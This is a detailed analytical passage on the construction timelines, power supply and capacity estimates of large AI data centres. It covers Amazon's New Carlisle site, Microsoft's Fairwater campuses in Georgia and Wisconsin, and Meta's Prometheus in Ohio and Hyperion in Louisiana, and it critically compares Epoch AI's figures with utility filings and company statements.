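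The utility replied that its terms for large customers protect its other customers. The long contracts and minimum payments reduce the risk that Amazon leaves other customers to pay for unused plants, but they alone do not settle how to divide the cost of new ones. In December 2025 the utility, Amazon, the state's consumer advocate and a group of industrial customers agreed on a modified plan, and the Citizens Action Coalition did not oppose it, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026).

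Amazon had promised at least 1,000 jobs and had made nearly that many hires by June 2026, according to Inside INdiana Business' *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires*. County council president Dan Schaetzle still wants to "slow down and just digest what we've already approved", according to Construction Owners. In November 2025, Amazon announced another $15 billion of data centres for northern Indiana, and Schaetzle said none of them would be in the county.

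## Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin

Microsoft has built two AI campuses to a design it calls Fairwater, one in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, Georgia, and the other in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Each took about twice as long from land clearing to first power as Abilene or New Carlisle, and then started with more than 300 MW. Both run on the public grid. Together they have about 1,005 MW of IT power, almost as much as New Carlisle. Microsoft has connected them by fibre-optic cable so they can work on the same model.

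### The two timelines

The developer QTS built the Atlanta campus and leases it to Microsoft. In Wisconsin, Microsoft is building its own campus, partly on land once meant for a factory for the electronics maker Foxconn. The table combines the dates from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and its entry for the Wisconsin site.

| Date | Campus | Event | Campus IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
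| 9 April 2023 | Atlanta | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| 14 July 2023 | Wisconsin | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| 14 October 2025 | Atlanta | Buildings 1 and 2 running | 321 |
| 16 April 2026 | Wisconsin | First facility running | 369 |
| 14 June 2026 | Atlanta | Buildings 3 and 4 running | 636 |
| 20 February 2027 | Wisconsin | Second facility, projected | 737 |
| 13 May 2028 | Wisconsin | Nine more buildings, projected | 2,263 |

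The first Atlanta date is well supported, because Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* also gives October 2025 as the site's start date. The June 2026 date is probably an inference, because Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image is from 13 May, and equipment was still lying around Building 4 in mid-May. Two more shells were going up on the campus, but Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will rent them.

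Two other figures for the first Wisconsin facility are close to Epoch's 369 MW. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives 337.6 MW of capacity without specifying the kind. Lockwood, whose website has notes on large supercomputers, gives 450 MW, which is close to Epoch's figure when converted to facility power (443 MW at a PUE of 1.2).

### Why the power arrives in blocks

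Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes the first Wisconsin facility as a single supercomputer, with all its AI chips on one network. An ordinary cloud data centre instead runs many small, separate jobs, so its owner can open it one hall at a time. Longer cables slow the exchange of data between chips, so Microsoft stacked the racks in Wisconsin on two floors to keep the cables short.

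Epoch counts three Wisconsin buildings, with 1.2 million square feet of floor space in total, as Building 1. Lockwood describes a two-storey building for the AI chips, a long single-storey one for storage and ordinary processors, and a cooling plant. The cooling plant has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, and serves the whole cluster. Microsoft therefore gains less from opening part of the facility early than Amazon does at New Carlisle, where each 57 MW building has its own simple cooling. In Atlanta, the buildings come in pairs. Building 1 looked ready before October 2025, but Epoch waited for Building 2 before counting either.

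Epoch adds all 369 MW in Wisconsin on one day, although Microsoft brought the equipment online over at least several weeks.

Because the blocks are so large, the measured ramp rate depends heavily on the end date. Atlanta added 315 MW in the eight months after first power, or about 39 MW a month. Its rate would have been zero if measured the day before the second block started, and it falls to 23 MW a month if measured through late November 2026 with nothing further added. Wisconsin's rate is still zero because it excludes the 369 MW that came online at first power this year.

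The ramp rate also excludes the first block, which is half of Atlanta's current capacity. Colossus 1 started with 35 MW, so its ramp rate includes nearly all of its capacity.

Microsoft describes each cluster as having "hundreds of thousands" of chips, which looks high for the first Wisconsin facility. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an engineering post about Atlanta, puts a rack of 72 chips at about 140 kilowatts. If servers take the same share of IT power as at Colossus 2, 369 MW could power about 2,300 racks, or 170,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because storage and ordinary processors use some of the power. By the same calculation, the four Atlanta buildings together could hold about 290,000 chips.

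### Atlanta without backup for its AI chips

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, supplies the Atlanta campus. Microsoft chose the site for its reliable grid power and says it can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability (about 53 minutes without power a year) for the cost of 99.9% (almost nine hours).

Microsoft considers this good enough to leave out three usual safeguards for the AI chips: on-site generators, backup batteries and a second power feed to each server. Leaving them out saves money and shortens construction. At New Carlisle, by comparison, the generators were usually the last visible equipment to go in.

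The exemption from backup power applies only to "the GPU fleet", Microsoft's term for the AI chips. Storage, cooling and network equipment may still have backup, but the post gives no details. Training can resume from its last save after a power cut, so the design suits it better than inference, unless Microsoft can quickly move its models' users to another site. The availability figure is also a claim about what the site can achieve, and the post appeared only a month after the campus started.

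Atlanta uses energy storage to smooth rapid swings in the training load, as xAI's campuses do with batteries. Microsoft describes three ways of reducing the swings: software gives the chips extra work during quiet moments, the chips limit their own power, and the storage absorbs part of the remaining swings. Storage can smooth the load without wasting electricity on extra work.

### New power plants for Wisconsin

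The Wisconsin campus had backup generators by September 2025. Microsoft (2026) said on display boards for a June public meeting that it runs them for testing and maintenance for much less than 24 hours a year. The area exceeds federal ozone limits, and Microsoft has fitted all the generators with catalytic equipment that removes more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides. An earlier brochure by Microsoft (2025) promised generators that can burn renewable biofuel. Microsoft's air permit application for the second facility also includes emergency generators. None of these documents shows whether the generators could power the AI chips or only the supporting equipment, so the backup design may be closer to Atlanta's than it appears.

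The local utility, We Energies, had to extend its network for the campus. Urban Milwaukee's *We Energies Will Spend $335 Million on Microsoft Development* describes a project for transformers, circuit breakers and other distribution equipment. The second facility's substation was already complete in September 2025, when the building had only a foundation, so the substation is unlikely to delay that facility. Rives and Bennett reported that the utility's parent company also plans to spend $4.1 billion on transmission projects for new demand between 2026 and 2030, though not all of it is for Microsoft.

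Epoch AI notes that the regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. That is well above the roughly 880 MW of facility power that the first two facilities together need at a PUE of 1.2. The full campus in Epoch's projection would need about 2,700 MW.

Much of the additional electricity will come from gas. In May 2025, state regulators approved almost $1.5 billion of new gas plants for We Energies (Tomich, 2025, *Wisconsin OKs gas-fired power to offset coal closures, serve data centers*). Consumer advocates and environmental groups objected that the utility had overlooked cheaper and cleaner options. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins defended the plants as necessary for a reliable grid. According to Urban Milwaukee, Commissioner Kristy Nieto said that data centres would add about 1,800 MW of demand and that We Energies wanted to meet 1,228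 MW of it with the Oak Creek and Paris plants.

The first Microsoft facility started 11 months after that approval, so older power plants almost certainly supplied it at first. The 1,228 MW would cover less than half of the full campus, and the area has other data centre customers. Urban Milwaukee also reported that We Energies has since proposed about 1.4 GW more gas, 1.1 GW of solar and a 180 MW battery project.

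In May 2026, the regulators approved a special electricity rate for very large customers, which is meant to make data centres pay for the plants and lines that serve them. The regulators lowered the size at which the rate applies. They also rejected the utility's proposal to split the cost of two new gas plants between data centres and its existing customers, according to Ozaukee Press' *Generator permit latest front in data center fight*. Microsoft says the rate leaves the company with the long-term risk of any plant built to serve it.

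Microsoft has also signed contracts for 1.45 GW of solar and battery projects in Wisconsin, to match its fossil power use with carbon-free energy elsewhere on the grid rather than to feed the campus directly. About 1.2 GW will not start coming online until December 2028, more than two and a half years after the first facility.

### From "early 2026" to "fully operational"

The first schedule in Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update*, from July 2023, had the first buildings complete in late 2026, when preparations for operation would begin. In September 2025, Microsoft promised in *Made in Wisconsin* to finish construction and bring the data centre online earlier, in "early 2026".

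In mid-April 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that Fairwater was "going live ahead of schedule". The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that the company had not clarified whether any computing work was running. Microsoft gave more detail in a notice to neighbours who had complained about a hum, *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026). In the entry for 15 April, it explained that equipment had been coming online for several weeks and that start-up work was still unfinished. The hum came from cooling fans running at high speed.

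Microsoft (2026) announced on 23 June that construction was complete and the facility was "fully operational", so the April statement covered the start-up period. Epoch's date of 16 April is reasonable for first power, though some servers may have started earlier. The full 369 MW may not have been available until June.

Microsoft was about half a year ahead of its 2023 schedule but not ahead of the "early 2026" promise, since start-up continued into the second half of April and construction finished in June.

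In the June announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the facility "the world’s most powerful supercomputer". By Epoch's estimates, four other campuses had more power at the time, including Microsoft's Atlanta site. Smith may have meant a single connected cluster, but the newest cluster at Colossus 2, with an estimated 456 MW, was probably still larger.

The noise dispute continued after the opening. On 18 June, Microsoft reported that its measures had fully resolved the hum, but residents sued over noise in July (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*).

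### When the second facility will start

Epoch's February 2027 date for the second Wisconsin facility is more than a year earlier than Microsoft's latest plans. In March 2026, Microsoft scheduled completion for early 2028. The display boards from June list completion as mid-2028, with a warning that a data centre may not be operating when construction ends.

Epoch bases its date partly on the time between the start of land clearing at the first facility and at the second. It also cites Microsoft's plan to complete the "southern datacenter buildings" in late 2026. But the construction log shows that this plan dates from July 2023 and refers to the first facility, so it is not evidence about the second.

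The pace of the first facility also suggests a 2028 start for the second. The first facility's steel was going up by late February 2024, and it started almost 26 months later. Steel framing for the second was under way in late January 2026, so the same interval would end in March 2028. But Epoch's May 2026 image shows the second facility's main shell almost complete, which suggests that at least part of it could start in 2027. Microsoft's date is the safer estimate for the full 737 MW.

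### From nine buildings to seven

Microsoft plans a much larger expansion northwest of the first two facilities, and has changed the design at least twice. In January 2026, the village board approved up to 15 more data centres, which Microsoft could build over the next decade (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). Lockwood describes these as nine buildings of 580,000 square feet and six of 568,000. By May, crews had replaced the earlier earthworks with grading for the nine-building layout.

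In October, Microsoft cut the plan from nine buildings to seven but raised the total floor space from about 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet. A spokesperson told Casey that the change would "ensure faster development" and did not reduce the company's ambition. The village's planning commission unanimously approved the new plan on 14 October, with more than a dozen conditions, and sent it to the village board. The village's development director expected the floor space to change again.

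Epoch's projection of 2,263 MW predates this redesign. It includes 1,526 MW for the nine buildings, or about 170 MW each. If the total stays the same, each of the seven would have about 218 MW, well below the 369 MW of the first facility. Microsoft could therefore open the expansion in smaller steps if it lets each building start separately. The projection leaves out the other six buildings, which have no confirmed construction dates.

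The projected date is probably too early as well. Epoch assumes an average building time of two years from May 2026 and projects that all nine buildings will be running in May 2028. The June boards show only the first four being completed in late 2028, with the rest following in sequence until 2030. The October redesign may shorten this schedule, but Microsoft has not published a new one with it.

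### Joining the sites by fibre

Microsoft has linked the two campuses and some of its older supercomputers through a dedicated fibre network called the AI wide area network (AI WAN). It says it spreads the work across sites because of the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said the largest models now need the infrastructure of more than two data centres. At a power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of total facility power to computing equipment power) of 1.2, the two campuses need about 760 and 440 MW of facility power at full load. A single campus of the same total size would need about 1,200 MW from one local grid.

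Training one model across both campuses is difficult because the chips have to keep in step. Each chip works through its share of the data, sends its results to the others and waits until all of them can update the model together, so a delay anywhere leaves the rest idle. The campuses are about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Light in a glass fibre needs at least five milliseconds to cover that distance, thousands of times longer than it needs to cross a building. According to Microsoft's engineering post, the company put the racks on two floors because the speed of light is a bottleneck even inside a data centre.

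Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year and made the routes between its sites as direct as possible. It also says training is no longer one continuous job. Developers adjust a model in several stages, generate synthetic training data and test the results, and some of these tasks need much less communication between chips than others. Microsoft can therefore keep a task that needs constant communication at one campus and run the others elsewhere.

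Sharing work in this way is plausible and would by itself let Microsoft use power in several places. Microsoft also makes a bolder claim, that distant campuses can train one model together as if they were a single machine, in weeks instead of months. Its posts contain no measurement to support this, such as the speed of the same training run on one campus and on two. When Microsoft described the new network in November 2025, the Wisconsin facility was still five months from starting, so the two Fairwater campuses could not yet have trained anything together. Data Center Frontier called the link an "architectural experiment".

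Microsoft is also still concentrating power at single sites. Its plans for Mount Pleasant could make that campus the largest in the world, and the company is also expanding at Abilene.

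## Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio

Meta assembled Prometheus from its own halls, leased buildings and fabric-covered tents. The tents went up in months but then stood idle because each group of six depended on its own gas plant, which was not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 471 MW of IT power at the end of August 2026 and projects 676 MW for 30 November. In June, Epoch thought much of this capacity was already running.

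### Halls, leased buildings and tents

Meta has been building data centres in New Albany, outside Columbus, since 2017. Prometheus stretches the full length of the town's business park, and Epoch AI numbers its buildings from 1 to 27. The first six are permanent buildings, including one that belongs to QTS, the developer of Microsoft's Atlanta campus. Another developer, Vantage, is putting up Buildings 13–15. The other 18 are tents, six at the southern end of the park (Buildings 7–12) and 12 at the northern end (Buildings 16–27).

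Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes each tent as a long aluminium frame covered in waterproof fabric and designed to withstand hurricanes. Meta calls the tents "rapid deployment structures" and can build one in months instead of the usual four years. Epoch's dates support this. Building 1, an ordinary hall, took three and a half years from land clearing to operation. At the northern site, Meta began clearing land around 1 June 2025, and five tents had roofs by 18 January 2026.

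The tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes this design as deliberately trading redundancy for speed.

Meta also had to adapt its older halls, some of which have no water loop for cooling chips. Measured AI reports that in those halls Meta spreads 72 Nvidia chips over two racks and adds four racks of equipment that passes their heat to the air. The same chips would need only one rack in a purpose-built hall. A dedicated network connects the scattered buildings so that their chips can work on the same model.

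### From 76 to 676 MW

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | 1 | 76 | Little construction work left, cars in the main car park |
| 18 January 2026 | 1–6 | 368 | All equipment in place, ground paved |
| 31 August 2026 | 1–10 | 471 | Infrared drone video |
| 30 November 2026 | 1–12 and 16–21 | 676 | Projected from the gas plants' schedules |

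The date of first power is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI also lists Building 4 as operational from 20 September 2025 but adds no power for it at that date. The listing follows Epoch AI's default rule for buildings with finished roofs.

The campus added 395 MW between October 2025 and the end of August 2026, or about 37 MW a month. Nearly three quarters of that came in January, when five permanent buildings started. Capacity then stayed flat for more than seven months. If the November increase happened on time, the average rises to 44 MW a month.

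### Why Meta turned to gas

The permanent buildings use the public grid. AEP Ohio, the local utility, has said that transmission in the area will take seven to ten years to catch up with demand, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025). PJM, the regional grid operator, had approved about $1.7 billion of transmission projects to bring more power into central Ohio, but they would come too late for a cluster due in 2026.

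Meta therefore ordered two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, from Williams, a pipeline company based in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Neither connects to the grid. Meta has signed a ten-year agreement with an option to extend it. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* predicts that the tents will eventually move to the grid. Ten years is also the upper end of AEP Ohio's estimate. Williams (2025) put the project's cost at about $2 billion.

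Socrates South took 17 months from its first state filing to operation, about three for permitting and 14 for construction. In *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026) credit this speed to an Ohio law that gave developers of off-grid plants more certainty. They contrast this timeline with the 7.4 years that gas projects typically spend on permitting in PJM's region. The comparison is uneven because the 7.4 years applies to projects seeking to sell power to the grid, while a data centre needs permission to take power from it, which is a separate process. Fisher and Abi-Nader also advocate off-grid supply.

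WOSU's *Meta secures supply of nuclear power to energize AI data centers* (2026) reported that Meta announced agreements with TerraPower, Oklo and Vistra in January 2026 to supply Prometheus. These agreements do not help power the tents. Vistra's reactors already run, but they feed the public grid, and Cleanview expects Oklo's to come online around 2030 at the earliest.

### Six tents, one plant

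Each of the two Socrates plants has 15 gas turbines, 15 piston engines and 45 battery containers. The 30 generators can deliver 258 MW on a hot day, but the state caps each plant's output at 200 MW. The tents have no other backup, so each plant relies on its spare capacity to keep delivering 200 MW when generators fail or need maintenance.

Each tent has about 26 MW of IT power, so six tents need roughly 185 to 215 MW of facility power at full load, about the output of one plant. The table shows how Epoch AI matches the tents to the plants. The capacities and approval dates come from Cleanview, Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*, and Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* (2026).

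| Plant | Capacity (MW) | State siting approval | Start | Tents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 | 9 June 2025 | By August 2026 | 7–12 |
| Socrates North | 200 | September 2025 | By early November 2026, according to Williams | 16–21 |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 | June 2026 | Planned for the third quarter of 2028 | 22–27 |

A finished tent cannot run until its plant does, and the plants take much longer to build. The five northern tents that had roofs in January got that far in less than eight months, whereas Williams took 14 months to build Socrates South. Only seven of the southern plant's turbines were in place in mid-January. By mid-May, Cleanview counted 11 complete turbines and seven of the 15 engines. Socrates North was started three months after Socrates South, and only seven of its turbines looked complete in early May.

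By Epoch's dates, the first northern tents could not start operating until more than ten months after they had roofs, about twice the 150 days Epoch normally allows for fitting out a building. For the last six tents, the gap would be about two years.

### The infrared evidence

On 31 August 2026, the company RAAD filmed the southern end of the campus with an infrared drone camera. Epoch AI identified the turbines running at Socrates South and added up their ratings to get 138.8 MW, or 69% of the plant's 200 MW. The roof vents were hot on Buildings 7–10 but not on Buildings 11 and 12, so four of the six tents (67%) were running.

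The video shows both hot turbines and warm tents, which are stronger evidence together than either would be alone. A hot turbine may only be undergoing a test, and engineers may be warming up a tent before its servers do any useful work. But Socrates South has no grid connection and supplies only the neighbouring tents, so power from its turbines should appear as heat under their roofs.

The close match between 69% and 67% is partly luck. The 200 MW is a cap on the plant's output, but its machines are rated at a total of about 276 MW by Cleanview's figures or 307.5 MW by Measured AI's. The running turbines accounted for only 45% to 50% of that total. A running turbine may also be producing well below its full output.

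Comparing megawatts is more useful. Four tents have 103 MW of IT power, which requires 124 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2 and 144 MW at 1.4. The 138.8 MW of running turbines could just about supply that. They could not have supplied six tents at full load but might have at average draw, and only the cold roofs rule out that possibility. This check is not fully independent either, because Epoch probably derived its figure for each tent from the size of the plant. The figure is almost exactly a sixth of 200 MW divided by a PUE of 1.3.

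Fisher and Abi-Nader wrote on 30 August that Socrates South was "delivering 200 MW", but 200 MW was the plant's capacity. The turbines that the video shows running the next day could have delivered at most about 139 MW.

### A substation built for Intel

The northern tents may also have drawn power from the Green Chapel substation, which AEP Ohio built for a planned Intel chip factory. Intel had contracted for up to 500 MW. The substation was nearly complete by August 2025, but the factory will not need it until 2031. Measured AI reports that AEP Ohio agreed to let Meta use up to 250 MW of the idle capacity from January 2026 to the end of 2028. The supply was to start at 120 MW by 1 March and reach 250 MW on 1 April, through four temporary lines that Meta pays to install and later remove.

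The substation is at the corner of Green Chapel Road and Clover Valley Road. *Tuesday hearing about a gas-fired power plant in Licking County* (Miller, 2026) places Meta's northern site south and west of those two roads, with Socrates North on the same land. The interim supply could therefore reach the northern tents, and 250 MW would be enough for six of them at full load. The dates also fit, because the interim supply would end a few months after Socrates the Younger is due.

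Epoch AI's timeline does not mention this supply. Epoch treats the northern tents as idle until their plants start and calls its 2028 date for the last six "conservative". A drone video from 19 August showed no turbines running at Socrates North, but the tents could still have been using grid power. Epoch reports roof heat for the southern tents but not for the northern ones.

If AEP Ohio delivered on schedule and Meta used the power for finished tents, Epoch's August figure could be about 150 MW too low. Measured AI's statement in mid-2026 that Prometheus already had more than 500 MW installed does not necessarily conflict with Epoch's figure at the time, 368 MW, because 368 MW of IT power is 515 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4, and chips can be installed before they have power. An infrared image of the northern tents from the summer could show whether Epoch's August figure was too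 low.

### How far the estimate moved

In a dataset from around June 2026, Epoch AI gave much higher figures for Prometheus than it does now. The older dataset measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so the table compares the two versions in that unit.

| Date | June 2026 dataset | October 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | 92,000 | 87,000 |
| 18 January 2026 | 410,000 | 419,000 |
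| 12 March 2026 | 490,000 | 419,000 |
| 18 May 2026 | 680,000 | 419,000 |
| 28 May 2026 | 760,000 | 419,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | 840,000 (forecast) | 536,000 |
| 1 October 2026 | 1,000,000 (forecast) | 536,000 |
| 30 November 2026 | No new step | 770,000 (projected) |

Epoch's older and current estimates nearly agree until January, while only permanent buildings were running. By 28 May, the older estimate of 760,000 H100-equivalents was 1.8 times the current one. At the current ratio of computing capacity to power, that much capacity would need about 667 MW of IT power, 300 MW more than Epoch now thinks was running. The error is larger than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch expects for most of its power figures.

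The difference of about 340,000 H100-equivalents is roughly what twelve tents would add. Epoch had probably counted those tents as running because their shells were finished, which would be reasonable at a campus where power was already available. The old figure for 28 May is nearly the same as the new one for 30 November, so Epoch seems to have sized the buildings consistently but dated their start about six months too early.

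The correction also changes the ranking. In the older dataset, Prometheus was the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity for a few weeks from 27 February, and again from 28 May. With 419,000 H100-equivalents, it would have been behind New Carlisle on both dates. In IT power, it was also behind Colossus 2 and Abilene in late May, and about level with Fairwater Wisconsin.

### Did the November step happen?

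The gas plants were probably ready in time. Williams (2026) announced on 3 August that the first phase of Socrates was complete and the second was on track for the fourth quarter. A drone video from 8 September showed a full set of turbines at Socrates North, but none were running, and Miller still described the plant as under construction on 2 October. A month later, Williams's chief executive, Chad Zamarin, said Socrates had come fully online ahead of schedule, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026). The title of a 3 November analyst's note listed on Morningstar's *WMB* page also refers to power projects entering service.

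Socrates North therefore seems to have started between early September and 2 November, about four weeks before Epoch's date for the tents. But Zamarin was describing the power plants, and the servers may not have been running yet. Epoch AI last updated its entry on 2 October, so its November figure is still a projection.

Four weeks after Williams announced the southern plant's completion, four of its six tents were running, which gives a rough guide to the delay. If the northern tents followed the same pattern and Buildings 11 and 12 had also started, the campus would have had about 625 MW at the end of November. The full 676 MW is plausible, but the best-supported figure is still 471 MW.

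### The promised gigawatt

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in July 2025 that Prometheus would come online in 2026 and described it as the world's first AI cluster of more than a gigawatt. Data Centre Magazine later still gave 2026 as the date for more than 1 GW.

By Epoch's figures, Meta will miss that date for both IT power and facility power. The projected 676 MW of IT power corresponds to 811 to 946 MW of facility power. Facility power would pass a gigawatt between January and July 2027, when the three Vantage buildings are due to bring IT power to 868 MW. IT power would not pass a gigawatt until July 2028, when Socrates the Younger starts and brings it to 1,022 MW. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have already passed a gigawatt of IT power, so Prometheus will not be the first.

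Meta's claim could still be defensible. If the last six tents are running on the interim grid supply, the campus has about 830 MW of IT power, or 996 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Meta may also count more capacity than Epoch does. Measured AI says Prometheus includes leased and cloud capacity elsewhere in the region.

### Objections to more gas

A fourth plant, the 500 MW NEO project, is awaiting approval. *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Cowan Becker, 2026), an appeal to oppose the project, says it is also for Prometheus. Land records suggest the same, since NEO's address, 11351 Jug Street, is on Measured AI's list of Meta's properties. Epoch's projection of 1,022 MW does not include any buildings that NEO might supply.

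Cowan Becker objects that the turbines are the least efficient type and that NEO could emit almost 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Socrates South could emit about 1.5 million tons, and 239 tons of nitrogen oxides, even with catalytic pollution controls on all its machines. As at the other campuses, these figures are potential emissions.

Fisher and Abi-Nader argue that off-grid plants protect other electricity customers because Meta and its suppliers pay for the plants and private lines themselves. This addresses concerns about bills, but the neighbours' main concern is air quality. *Data centers and gas power in New Albany, Ohio*, from the local campaign site The Ground Rules, lists seven gas plants, built or planned, in and around the business park, totalling 1,936 MW. Meta's four would account for 1,150 MW of that. The state's environmental agency has scheduled a hearing on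 NEO's air permit for 17 December, and the siting board could decide on the plant the same day.

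## Meta's Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana

Hyperion has no measured ramp rate yet, because Epoch AI still put it at 0 MW in its update of 27 November 2026. The campus is on former farmland in north-east Louisiana, and Meta has nearly finished several of its nine buildings. Epoch assumes that none of the buildings will run until the local utility completes two gas plants beside them at the end of 2028, but the utility's filings suggest that some could start earlier on grid power.

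### From farmland to finished roofs

Louisiana bought the site, at Holly Ridge, in 2006, hoping to attract a car factory, which never came. *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Meta leased the land in 2024 and bought it in 2025. In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data centre there with 4 million square feet of floor space. About 3,700 people were working on the project by March 2026.

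| Date | Construction recorded by Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Land clearing begins |
| 19 October 2025 | Foundations under way for the main buildings |
| 19 April 2026 | Roofs finished on Buildings 1 and 2, with cooling well advanced |
| 19 September 2026 | Buildings 1–3 complete and their cooling nearly installed; Buildings 5–7 close behind; Buildings 4 and 8 under construction; Building 9 only an outline |

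Under Epoch's usual 150-day rule, Buildings 1 and 2 would be running by mid-September 2026, or slightly later because the cooling is unfinished. Epoch instead projects first power on 31 December 2028, which would leave both buildings idle for more than two years, about as long as the last of Meta's tents in Ohio.

On that date, Epoch expects all nine buildings to start with a combined 1,117 MW. It expects the campus to reach 2,064 MW a year later, by which time it would have cost about $78 billion, including chips.

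### Three gas plants

The utility is Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest. It applied for the plants on 30 October 2024, five weeks before Meta announced the campus, according to a later motion (Entergy Louisiana, 2025). It asked to build three combined-cycle plants of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total. In these plants, the hot exhaust of a gas turbine makes steam for a second turbine. They get more electricity from the same gas than the trailer-mounted turbines at xAI's campuses, but they take years to build.

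The Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state regulator, approved the plan on 20 August 2025. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups had opposed it, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

Two of the plants, together called Franklin Farms, are under construction beside the campus. Entergy Louisiana expects them in late 2028 and the third by the end of 2029. The third will be at Entergy's Waterford site in St. Charles Parish, near New Orleans at the other end of the state, though Epoch describes it as "nearby". Its electricity can reach Hyperion only through the public grid.

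The 2028 date looks tight. *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that construction at Franklin Farms began in December 2025. Entergy has told the regulator that a new combined-cycle plant takes about 40 months to build, which would put completion in April 2029. Industrial Info Resources' *Louisiana greenlights massive power projects for Meta data center* gives mid-2029.

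Hyperion also needs new connections to the grid. In June 2025, Entergy Louisiana began building the Smalling Substation, which Meta is paying for, to link the campus to high-voltage lines (Entergy Louisiana, 2025). A factsheet from Entergy Louisiana describes another substation and two 500-kilovolt lines in the area, to be built from summer 2026 to the end of 2027. Entergy is also building a roughly 60-mile, 500-kilovolt line between Mount Olive and Sarepta.

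### Could some buildings start before the turbines?

Entergy's filings from 2024 and 2025 point to an earlier start than Epoch assumes. Entergy told the regulator that Meta would take power for construction from 2025 and ramp up to full load by 2029, according to *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (Glick, 2025), which the energy consultant wrote for the Sierra Club. That ramp is hard to reconcile with no servers running until the last day of 2028.

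The supply contract also suggests that Meta expected power before 2029. Catherine Kunkel's *Direct Testimony* (2025), prepared for two groups opposing the application, gives the contract's first term as 15 years, ending on 30 November 2041. That implies a start around 1 December 2026, two years before the first plants are due. The contract may begin well before the servers start running, but Meta would have little reason to commit to monthly minimum payments so early if it expected no power until 2029.

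Entergy also planned to use power from sources other than the three plants. Glick found that Meta's expected load exceeded the plants' combined capacity and that Entergy would have to make up the difference from its existing plants, other companies or new construction. Entergy had already asked owners of existing power plants for offers in June 2024.

The most recent evidence comes from Entergy's plan to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1,263 MW gas plant in Texas. R. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the regulator's staff, testified that Entergy wants the plant because it expects a power shortage in the next few years, and that this expected shortage is mainly due to how much power Meta needs and how soon (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). If all of Meta's buildings were going to wait for their own plants, their demand would add much less to a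 near-term shortage.

Epoch's projection relies on other grid power, but only in 2029. Its second step adds 947 MW of IT power when a 754 MW plant opens. At a PUE of 1.2, the full 2,064 MW of IT power would require about 2,480 MW of facility power, roughly 215 MW more than all three plants can produce.

An average building at Hyperion will eventually have about 229 MW of IT power, or 275 MW of facility power. The grid would therefore need to supply only a small part of the campus's final load to start the first building. The new 500-kilovolt lines should be ready a year before the turbines, which makes 2028 a plausible year for first power. An earlier start would depend on how much the existing lines can carry.

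Neither Entergy nor Meta has given a public date for the first servers. The public versions of the 2025 testimony omit Meta's load in megawatts, and in August 2026 the commission cancelled a subpoena that would have made Meta disclose more about its plans (Arbaje, 2026, *Meta hides data center info*). Epoch's date is therefore a cautious choice, best read as the latest likely start if the plants are on time.

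### A later date for a larger campus

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to reach full capacity in late 2027 or early 2028. It now expects 2,064 MW at the end of 2029, about two years later. Epoch seems to have switched from tracking the buildings to tracking their power supply, so most of that change probably doesn't reflect a new delay. Kunkel's testimony from April 2025 already gives December 2028 and December 2029 as Entergy's dates for the power plants. Meta's first public estimate was completion in 2030, as Brook and Sainz (2024) reported in *Meta will build a $10 billion AI data center in Louisiana*.

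Meta has more than doubled its plans for Hyperion. In late 2025 it bought about 1,400 acres next to its original 2,250 (Goldman, 2026, *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl*). In March 2026 it agreed to pay for seven more gas plants (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). That July it committed more than $50 billion to a campus of nearly 10 million square feet and "5 gigawatts of IT capacity" (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*).

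The announcement gives no completion date for the 5 GW. Epoch's figure of 2,064 MW covers only the first nine buildings and is about 41% of the 5 GW.

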